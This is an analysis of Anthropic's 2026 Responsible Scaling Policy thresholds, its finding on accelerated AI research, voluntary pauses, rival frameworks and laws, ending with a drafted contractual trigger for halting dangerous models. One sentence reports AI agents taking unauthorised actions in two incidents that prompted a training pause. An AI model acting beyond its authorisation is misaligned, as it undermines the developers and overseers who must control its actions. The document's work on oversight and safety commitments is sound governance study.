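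On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed its lower threshold for AI research, the ability to do an entry-level researcher's job. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to make a formal case that it had the risk of misaligned models under control. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy removed the threshold and the requirement attached to it. Anthropic kept much of the work. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model concerned, Claude Opus 4.6, and the new policy still requires analysis of this danger.

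### When the policy requires a delay now

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. It separates the company's own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The only commitments to delay are in an appendix and depend on what competitors are doing. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that Anthropic concludes have crossed its threshold for automated AI research.

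| Situation | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model or soon will, with "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model" | Delay until it has a "strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained", or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind | Delay until it can "meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors" |
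| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but "not necessarily delay" |
| Competitors are close, and at least one cannot show that it is careful | No delay required |

The last row follows from the other three, though the policy does not state it. It also describes a close race, when a pause would be most valuable to the public and most expensive for the company. One careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the second commitment. If four rivals each had an independent 80% chance of being able to show that they were careful, the chance that all four could do so would be only 41%.

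Anthropic judges for itself whether the evidence about its rivals is "clear" or "strong". Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve the risk assessments and decide what to do about them. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose the same risk anyway, the risk report also needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that can appoint board members. The trust must also approve the outside reviewers and can demand a review.

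The trust has less power over amendments. The same two officers propose changes and the board approves them "in consultation with" the trust, so the trust cannot block a change. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect and record what changed.

Anthropic may be more cautious than the policy requires. A revision in April 2026 made clear that Anthropic could pause in other situations, and the current text adds that it "would strongly consider" doing so.

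### Doubling the pace of progress

Anthropic considers its threshold for automated AI research met in either of two cases. In the first, its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. In the second, AI progress accelerates dramatically, which Anthropic defines as follows:

- It must "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
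- It must be plausible that automated research or engineering explains a substantial part of the doubling.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration must seem likely.

Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. In the policy's example, a company normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, which together are worth a ninefold increase in computing power. Two years of that progress would be worth an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), so the company would need to achieve that in a single year to double its rate.

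If computing power still only triples, the algorithms have to improve 27-fold to reach 81. That is three years' worth of algorithmic progress in one, so AI would have to triple the speed of the part it helps with to double the total.

Requiring progress to beat both rates makes the threshold harder to reach when other sources of progress slow or stop. Suppose the company's computing power stops growing while AI drives a 27-fold improvement in algorithms in a year. Without AI, the company would have expected only a threefold gain. Because gains compound, a 27-fold gain equals three successive threefold gains, so AI has tripled the rate. But the earlier rate was ninefold a year, or two threefold gains, so progress is only one and a half times as fast as before and the threshold is not met.

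Anthropic settled this point in version 3.4, which says the threshold is not met if overall progress is constant or slowing, however much slower it would have been without AI. Anthropic said it wanted to detect progress that feeds on itself, and that a constant rate is weak evidence of that. It also admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and the company's next risk report described its models as they stood on 15 July, so the new wording applied almost at once to a result very close to the threshold. The report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR calculated from the unredacted version that Anthropic's figures implied 1.97. With the policy's example rates, a factor of 1.97 means a 76-fold increase in a year, compared with 81-fold for a factor of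 2, and that gap is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number.

### The finding of 10 November

Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold in the documents for its stock market listing. Zinner compared the successive versions:

| Date in 2026 | Document | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Prospectus | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
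| 2 November | First amendment | It had failed to notice one in the past, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | It did not consider that this model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | It had met the threshold, judging by expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

The last two statements are compatible because the system card concerned one model, while the filing concerned the direction of the company's research. The words "observe or expect" also let Anthropic base a finding on a forecast. This is good drafting because the research behind faster progress is finished by the time test scores show it, so a trigger that waited for the scores would act late, as triggers based on bank capital do.

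But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when. Its redactions also kept METR from publishing forecasts of those models' results.

Zinner found no separate announcement of the finding in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Investors can sue a company over a materially false or misleading prospectus, so Anthropic had a strong reason to keep its own up to date. It may therefore have declared the finding more because of a law written to protect shareholders than because of anything in its safety policy.

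What did the policy require next? Anthropic had listed several plans for this threshold:

- ambitious research projects on security
- an "eyes on everything" system that would log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats
- systematic tests of its models' alignment
- an internal team better at defeating its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to try
- regular risk reports with outside review.

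Anthropic had started the research projects by April. It finished the work on defeating its filters against biological weapons on 6 October, nearly three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

It is less clear whether the duty to get an outside review applies. That duty covers heavily redacted risk reports on "highly capable" models, and Anthropic had just said that its newest released model probably did not qualify. Because the duty depends on a particular model, a finding about the company's overall pace may not trigger it. METR had reviewed the relevant part of the August report anyway, but the policy had not required Anthropic to allow this.

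The finding did not require a delay either. The first commitment in the appendix covers models that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so a forecast could activate it. But it applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, and OpenAI and Google were releasing models of similar strength. Anthropic wrote in the filing that it was "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

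### The pause of 30 November

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. On 30 November, Amodei disclosed three separate restrictions, which some news reports treated as one:

- Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quoted Amodei as saying that they were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require.
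- It had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.
- It had moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that models already on sale were unaffected.

Amodei said no particular incident had caused the training delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if safety and security had not improved enough by January. The company was also moving more than 100 staff from building models to safety and security work, and would trial a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one.

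The policy did not require any of the three restrictions, and Amodei did not present them as consequences of the finding on 10 November. The release pause resembles the promise of 2023 in that Anthropic held back models because their safeguards were not good enough. But under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to meet a published standard before continuing. Now it can resume when it is satisfied, without amending anything.

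The delay may also achieve little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a model to estimate that postponing pretraining by six weeks would set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue, though he thought this estimate slightly too low. The 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic kept it up while AI increasingly automated research. It would then delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, but they suggest that restricting how a company uses its models can matter more than when training starts.

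*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Rumours of a breakthrough in breaking encryption were circulating at the same time, so the rise alone is weak evidence that investors did not mind the pause.

Companies had paused voluntarily before. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI's pause over Astra in August came days after Anthropic had insisted that its own measures were sound enough for it not to slow down. Within two weeks, Anthropic revealed that it too had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks, after its AI agents took unauthorised actions in two incidents (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). Companies can choose to slow down under public pressure, but these pauses lasted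 only weeks, and the companies chose the length.

Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December, but version 3.4 remained the current policy. In October the company said it would produce a framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). It plans to start training its next model that same month.

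### Rival frameworks

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also define their thresholds in words, judge for themselves whether a model has crossed them, and can change them without anyone else's agreement. The table uses OpenAI's framework of April 2025, Google DeepMind's of September 2025 and Meta's of February 2025. Meta has updated its framework since then, and OpenAI was revising its own in August 2026.

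| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example of a threshold | Critical: AI makes a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | AI substantially accelerates AI progress compared with historical rates | Critical: a model would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack, and the company cannot reduce the risk | AI progress doubles |
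| Who declares | Company leaders, advised by an internal group | Internal governance bodies | Senior company leaders | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Consequence | Halt until safeguards for Critical models exist | Stronger security; release only after approval of a safety case | Stop development | Planned safeguards; delay only in certain competitive situations |
| Who can amend | The company | The company | The company | The board, after consulting the trust |
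| Effect of careless rivals | May lower safeguards, under conditions | May affect whether it follows the framework | Can make a model's contribution less "unique" | Can remove the duty to delay |

The thresholds for AI research differ widely. If AI tripled the pace of progress, it would be well over Anthropic's threshold but short of the fivefold acceleration in OpenAI's definition of Critical. An AI agent that outperformed the best human research scientists would also meet OpenAI's definition, whatever the pace of progress.

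All four companies make the same exception, but under different conditions. OpenAI's clause is the most demanding, because a rival must have released a dangerous system and OpenAI must remain more protective than that rival. Google DeepMind said more generally that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

Meta's exception is part of the threshold, which a model crosses only if it would "uniquely" enable an attack. If a competitor releases a model that could help the attacker just as much, Meta's model no longer crosses the threshold. A second such model adds less harm than the first, but it can still reach more people, have weaker filters or remain available after the first developer fixes its own.

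Together these clauses let the least careful developer influence everyone else's safeguards. OpenAI's requirement to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's limits this effect, because even two companies with that clause could not lower each other's safeguards below those of the first careless developer. The other companies' terms set no such minimum.

### What the laws add

A voluntary framework has legal force only if a law requires the company to follow it. Three sets of rules now require this to some extent.

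California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and its main duties apply to developers that have crossed the 10²⁶ compute threshold and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and what they do about it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. The law also protects employees who report certain dangers.

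New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the act close to California's law. The New York act gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California for incidents that pose no imminent danger to life.

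The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Code of Practice of July 2025 is a voluntary way to show compliance. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to define risk levels in advance and to go ahead with a model only if they find its risks acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, so it has to show compliance another way.

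| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a company follow its framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it signed the Code |
| What must it do after changing it? | Publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change | Publish the change and its reasons | Record what changed and why, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
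| Can officials stop a model? | No | No | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall it |

The penalties differ greatly in size. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $1 million about every ten minutes, so a Californian fine would matter mainly for the publicity. The European maximum for the same company would be $1.5 billion, and the European Commission has been able to impose such fines on these developers since August 2026.

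A company can also choose which promises to put in the document that the law covers. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and deals with SB 53 in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. The state can penalise Anthropic for breaking that framework, but breaking a promise in the Responsible Scaling Policy would not automatically violate the law. The ban on misleading statements offers some protection, since Anthropic could not safely claim to follow the policy while breaking it.

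### Rewriting a threshold legally

None of these laws forbids a company from raising its own thresholds. Suppose a developer in California has promised not to release a model that scores 70 or more on a test of dangerous ability, and its new model scores 74. Releasing the model would break the law, but the developer can first raise the limit to 80, release the model the next day, and publish its justification up to 30 days later. The law therefore gives the developer a reason to amend its limit instead of ignoring it. Outsiders can see an amendment more easily than a breach, but it is no harder for the developer to make.

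Publicity can still matter, because employees, customers and journalists can compare the two versions, and the company has to give a reason for the change and then defend it. A delay before a looser threshold takes effect would help more, but neither state law requires one. Kydland and Prescott suggested a two-year delay for economic rules.

The European rules come closest to limiting how a company can rewrite its framework. The Code requires a framework to be "state-of-the-art", and the Commission can decide that a weakened one no longer satisfies the Act. It can then demand changes or, in a serious case, take the model off the European market. But no test score triggers these powers. The Commission decides whether to use them, and it may face strong political pressure.

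Amodei has proposed a law that is closer to an automatic trigger. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), his November essay asked for a law that could block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve to match. He suggested that a federal agency could decide when a pause was justified. Such a law would apply the core of Anthropic's 2023 promise to every developer, which would answer the objection, at least within the United States, that rivals would continue if one company paused.

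Lifland supported giving the government this power but expected constant disputes over whether a model was safe enough, because the science of risk assessment is too weak to settle them. He preferred to cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research, which is easier to measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed with Amodei that states should remain free to pass stricter safety laws than Congress does, and that compliance should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes carelessly. A company that lawfully loosened its threshold could then have to explain that decision to a court if the model later injured someone.

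## Drafting a trigger and testing it against past failures

None of the laws in California, New York and the European Union contains an automatic trigger, so for now a developer that wants one has to write its own. The sample trigger below covers one danger, a model that can break into well-defended computer systems without human help. It could go into a contract between two companies or, with small changes, into a developer's own safety framework. The numbers are illustrative.

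### A specimen trigger

1. *Models covered.* These terms cover every model that the developer or its affiliates hold, released or not, and every team of models that they run together.
2. *Warning line.* A model reaches the warning line if it scores 58 or more in any round of the panel's standard hacking test.
3. *Hard line.* A model reaches the hard line if, working alone with its safeguards switched off, it takes control of at least two of the panel's ten replica systems within two weeks. It also reaches the hard line if the panel finds at least a 30% chance that it could do so with better tools or more effort.
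4. *Testing.* The panel gives the developer's most capable model the hacking test on random dates, never more than 12 weeks apart. If the test is over a week late for any reason, the model counts as having reached the warning line. The panel starts the replica trial within 30 days after a model reaches that line.
5. *Declaration.* The panel publishes its finding within 60 days after the model reaches the warning line. If it does not, the model counts as having reached the hard line. An outside institution appoints the panel's five members for single terms and pays them from a fund that the developer fills in advance.
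6. *Consequences.* At the warning line, the developer tightens security and may not publish the model's weights. At the hard line, it also may not release the model, and only named safety and security staff may use it. After 30 days it stops training the model further. After 90 days it stops training any model at least as capable. Services that run on other models continue.
7. *Ending the steps.* Each step starts without anyone's approval. It ends only when four panel members vote that the finding was wrong or that the developer has the safeguards listed in the annex. Until then, the panel may let named defenders use the model under supervision, for up to 30 days at a time.
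8. *Review.* The developer may demand new tests by a different team, for a fee that it does not get back. That team reports to the panel within 21 days, and the steps continue meanwhile.
9. *Amendments.* The developer may tighten these terms at any time. Loosening them requires the written consent of the guardian, a named charity with no financial interest in AI companies. A looser term takes effect 12 months after that consent and never applies to a model that already existed. Changes to this term must meet the same conditions.
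10. *Enforcement.* The guardian may ask a court to order compliance. The developer leaves a bond with an independent holder, and forfeits all of it if it releases a model in breach of these terms, hides a model or shuts out the panel's testers.

### What the terms are for

The two lines use different measures because they serve different purposes. The hacking test is cheap enough to repeat often, and its line of 58 comes from the earlier example, in which a score of 70 was dangerous. The replica trial is slow and expensive but resembles the real danger much more closely. A model with a 30% chance of breaking into each replica would break into at least two of the ten about 85% of the time, while a model with a 3% chance would do so about 3% of the time.

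The trial can still miss an ability that the testers fail to draw out. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model make several attempts and keeping the best. The contract's annex should specify the minimum effort testers must make. The panel can also declare the threshold crossed when a trial doesn't find the ability, but it cannot overrule a trial that does.

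Random test dates stop the developer from planning to finish a stronger version the day after a test. But if the panel drew lots each week with a one-in-eight chance of testing, about a fifth of all 12-week periods would pass without a test, so the terms also set a maximum gap. At the earlier rate of two points a month, a model would gain less than six points in 12 weeks, about half the distance from the warning line to the dangerous level.

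Late tests and late findings count against the developer, which gives it a reason to cooperate. But this rule would also let a lazy or hostile panel impose a halt by doing nothing, so the institution that appoints the panel's members should be able to replace them within days.

The first step bars the developer from publishing the weights, because publication can't be reversed. The most expensive restrictions come later, so an early false alarm is bearable. A developer that crosses the threshold by building a very capable model has not broken a promise, so the consequences can be gradual. If it releases the model despite the bar, it should lose the whole bond. Halac and Yared (2022) studied a government that obeys its own spending rule only because of limited penalties. They found that, under certain conditions, the best rule is a deficit limit with the largest available penalty for any violation.

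The 12-month delay applies Kydland and Prescott's idea of slow amendment to a field where several new models may appear in a year. To give a safety framework the same protection, the developer would have to sign a separate agreement with the guardian. In English law, this agreement could be a deed, which binds the signer even if nobody gives anything in return.

### A way out that costs something

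The review in term 8 is an escape clause. Halac and Yared (*Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, 2016) worked out when such a clause improves a rule. They extended Amador and colleagues' model, in which an agent knows more than the principal who sets the rule but wants to go too far. Their extension lets the principal pay for an audit that reveals what the agent needs.

If audits are cheap enough, the best rule still sets a limit, but lets the agent exceed it by accepting an audit. The audited agent then gets what the principal would have chosen with the same information. This rule also restrains agents who aren't audited, because they can't get more by exaggerating their need. Auditing every agent is never the best rule, however cheap audits are.

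If audits cost more, the principal may do better by auditing only mid-sized requests, which saves the cost of auditing the largest ones. But this works only if the principal can commit to outcomes that it will later want to change. If it can't, a limit with an escape clause is best whenever auditing is worthwhile. The main model assumes that audits reveal the exact truth, but AI tests don't.

Escape clauses are common. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) describes how governments may set tariffs freely below an agreed cap but must verify their circumstances to exceed it. According to Halac and Yared, Germany tightened the escape clause in its fiscal rule in 2010, which had allowed extra borrowing during a "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium". The new clause required a natural disaster or an unusual emergency outside the government's control, and parliament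 had to approve both the borrowing and a plan to reverse it.

The penalty for using an escape clause matters too. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, modelled two governments whose industries sometimes press them to break a trade agreement. Governments use the clause constantly if the penalty is too light, so the agreement achieves little, but a government under severe pressure abandons the agreement if the penalty is too heavy. With a moderate penalty, the government accepts it, breaks the rule for a while and then returns with its reputation intact. An escape clause also makes the agreement easier to reach, which is useful for a trigger that developers must accept voluntarily.

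The earlier worked example can be used to estimate a rough fee for the review. In that example, acting on an alarm costs the developer 30, and the developer bears 20 of the harm if a dangerous model goes ahead. Suppose the review team wrongly clears 10% of real crossings and correctly clears 90% of false alarms. Ignoring the delay, a developer that knows its model has crossed the line expects to gain 0.1 × (30 − 20) = 1 from a review, while one that knows the alarm is false expects to gain 0.9 × 30 = 27. Any fee between 1 and 27 therefore deters a developer from seeking a review when it knows the crossing is real, but not when it knows the alarm is false. If the fee is 5 and equals the real cost of the review, the rule's expected loss to everyone drops from 9.8 to about 8.0.

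A developer will avoid the fee if it can find a cheaper alternative. Rosendorff and Milner noted that countries can accuse exporters of unfair pricing instead of using the trade escape clause, which would require them to pay compensation. An AI developer would similarly skip the review if it could amend the trigger without penalty, so every way of avoiding the review has to carry some penalty.

### Bonds, escrow and switches

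The developer also needs a reason to obey the rule when breaking it would benefit the developer. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) asked how the United States could convince rival states that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. A developer that promises to halt has two of the same problems. By the time it has to keep the promise, the developer may be so powerful that today's penalties look trivial, and it may have new leaders, or its leaders may want different things.

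One approach is *tying hands*, which means attaching a penalty to breaking a promise. In Patell and Guest's model, this restrains an aggressive state only if the penalty is at least as large as what the state would gain. For a developer, damage to its reputation is part of the penalty, and a bond can provide the rest. If releasing a model early would earn $5 billion and the developer has an 80% chance of losing its bond for doing so, the bond must be at least $6.25 billion. A fixed sum deters less as the developer grows, so the bond could consist partly of its own shares.

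*Sunk costs* are payments the developer makes now and never gets back, such as the cost of a new safety laboratory. They are weak evidence of good intentions, because a state that plans to exploit its power gains even more from appearing trustworthy and will pay them too. Patell and Guest found the same weakness in instalment costs, which a state pays later whatever it does. Both kinds of spending can still be useful for an AI trigger, because safeguards already built make a halt shorter and regular payments into the panel's fund keep the panel working.

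In *escrow*, a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the owner keeps its promise. Patell and Guest identified three difficulties:

- If the holder returns the assets on a fixed date, the owner can wait until then and break the promise the next day.
- An amount large enough to deter a breach may be too large for the owner to accept.
- A very powerful owner might take the assets back by force.

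One proposal is to hold computer chips in escrow indefinitely. The owner uses them remotely, but the facility housing them can cut off access or destroy them if the owner breaks the agreement. This would be easier for AI developers than for a government because they already rent many of their chips from cloud companies. A developer is also less able than a state to take the chips back by force, though it could delay the holder with lawsuits. The cloud company would need to be one that does not profit from the developer's success, which rules out Microsoft and Amazon for OpenAI because both own shares in it.

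*Automatic degradation* takes effect without a holder having to decide. Patell and Guest describe a switch that cuts power to important military data centres when it detects that their owner has attacked first, and they cite the Iran snapback as a partial precedent. An AI version could reduce a developer's computing power by a quarter each month after a proven breach. It would need a signal that neither the developer nor a hostile rival could forge, and separate power for essential services. It would also have to cover any new data centre. Patell and Guest were unsure whether anyone should be able to stop such a mechanism, because a stop button could be used to evade it, but a false alarm would be disastrous without one. The same choice arises in term 7, where four votes can end a halt.

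AI chips might one day enforce a commitment directly. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes devices that would hold their users to a set of rules for a fixed period, prove to others that the rules are in force, and prevent the user from cancelling them. Users would renew well before the period ended, so others would have some warning if one refused. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology could take several years to develop, so a trigger written in 2026 has to rely on contracts and courts.

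### Nine earlier failures

The numbers in the third column refer to the specimen's terms.

| Failure | Earlier case | Terms that help | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow measure | Bank capital that stayed high until shortly before failure | Early warning line and frequent tests (2, 4) | A sudden jump in ability between tests |
| Backdated figures | IndyMac's $18 million | The panel chooses the date and runs the test (4) | The developer may hide its best model |
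| Price feedback | Bonds that convert at a set share price | Safeguards off during tests; declarers with no stake (3, 5) | The developer may rush a release before the expected finding |
| Redesign under the line | Nvidia's slower chips for China | Coverage of teams of models; a finding based on likely ability (1, 3) | Developers cannot fully predict the panel's judgment |
| Friendly certification | US certificates that Pakistan had no bomb | Outside appointment and automatic deadlines (5) | Experts may hope to work for the developer later |
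| Disputed discretionary event | The Credit Suisse write-off | A stated standard of evidence (3) | Experts can disagree about whether the chance is 30% |
| Legislative waiver | Congress's relief for wheat exports | Guardian's consent and a 12-month delay (9) | A legislature can override a contract |
| Deletion by mutual consent | The OpenAI–Microsoft AGI clause | Guardian's consent and right to sue (9, 10) | The guardian may give in |
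| Unilateral rewrite | Anthropic's dropped promise to pause | The same, through a separate agreement (9, 10) | No developer has to sign |

The hidden model is the hardest of these problems for the panel to solve alone, because the panel can test only the models it knows about. Employees can help. Anthropic, for example, has promised to share its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees and to let staff report breaches of its policy anonymously. The specimen's annex could require both, with reports going directly to the panel.

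### Objections

A false alarm could still do great damage. The specimen limits the damage by keeping other services running and letting defenders use the restricted model. Suppose the hard-line steps cost the developer 0.1 a day in the first month. If a review exposes the false alarm after 21 days and the panel acts at once, the developer loses 2.1 plus the fee, instead of the 30 in the worked example. But in those three weeks it might also lose an important customer or its lead over a rival, and a later vote cannot restore either.

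Rivals outside the agreement are a more serious problem. In the worked example, the expected harm after a positive test was 69, and the loss from halting was 30. If a rival has probability r of causing the same harm anyway, halting prevents only 69 × (1 − r), which is less than 30 once r exceeds about 57%. This calculation somewhat overstates the case against halting, because a second dangerous model usually adds some harm.

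Any exception for rivals should be in the trigger from the start, and the panel should decide whether it applies. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that if Anthropic's promise to pause had always depended on other companies, Anthropic could have stated this directly in the policy. In the specimen, the testing, the warning line and the ban on publishing weights could bind the developer immediately, while the halts after 30 and 90 days could take effect only once named rivals had signed the same terms. The panel would still publish its findings, which would warn governments even if nobody halted. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes a similar benefit in Anthropic's risk reports, which let the company signal that the whole industry's risk is too high even when it decides to go ahead.

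An agreement among rivals could also collapse quickly. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that if states only monitor each other's compliance, they keep large amounts of unrestricted computing power. Once one defects, the others can immediately use theirs for whatever the agreement had banned. Companies could do the same. Putting chips in escrow would slow such a race, but only among the companies that agreed to it.

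The developer might also capture the panel. Anthropic's policy excludes outside reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff. It also warns against choosing teams whose income and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The same rules should apply to the panel, and its members should agree not to work for the developer for some years afterwards.

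Requiring four of the five votes to end a halt gives further protection, though a mistaken halt may last longer. If the developer had an independent 20% chance of winning over each member, it would get at least three votes about 6% of the time but at least four only 0.7% of the time. If each honest member had an independent 90% chance of recognising a false alarm, at least three would do so 99% of the time and at least four 92%. These figures are too optimistic, because experts who share friends, employers and assumptions tend to make the same mistakes. The field is small, so finding five qualified people with no ties to any developer may be the hardest practical requirement in the specimen.

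Finally, the tests may become outdated within months. When Anthropic revised its policy in 2024, it stopped specifying its tests in advance, because the most accurate ones changed too often for its board to approve each one. The specimen fixes the panel's authority over the tests and lets the panel replace the questions without a formal amendment. To keep the line in the same place, the panel should give the old and new tests to the same few models and set the new line at the equivalent score. Each test should also expire after six months unless the panel renews it. If a test expires without a replacement, the next test will be late, and under term 4 the model will be treated as having reached the warning line.

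Human performance is a more stable reference point. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper described an experiment in which novices attempt a task while a human expert, playing the role of a future AI model, advises them by text message. The results show where expert help matters most, and the conversations can be turned into quick tests for real models. For the hacking trial, the panel could pay professional attackers to attempt the ten replicas and set the threshold by how many they break into. This would keep the threshold meaningful as test scores rise, but the panel would have to rebuild the replicas as real defences improved. The trial would also measure only the kinds of attack that somebody had thought to include.
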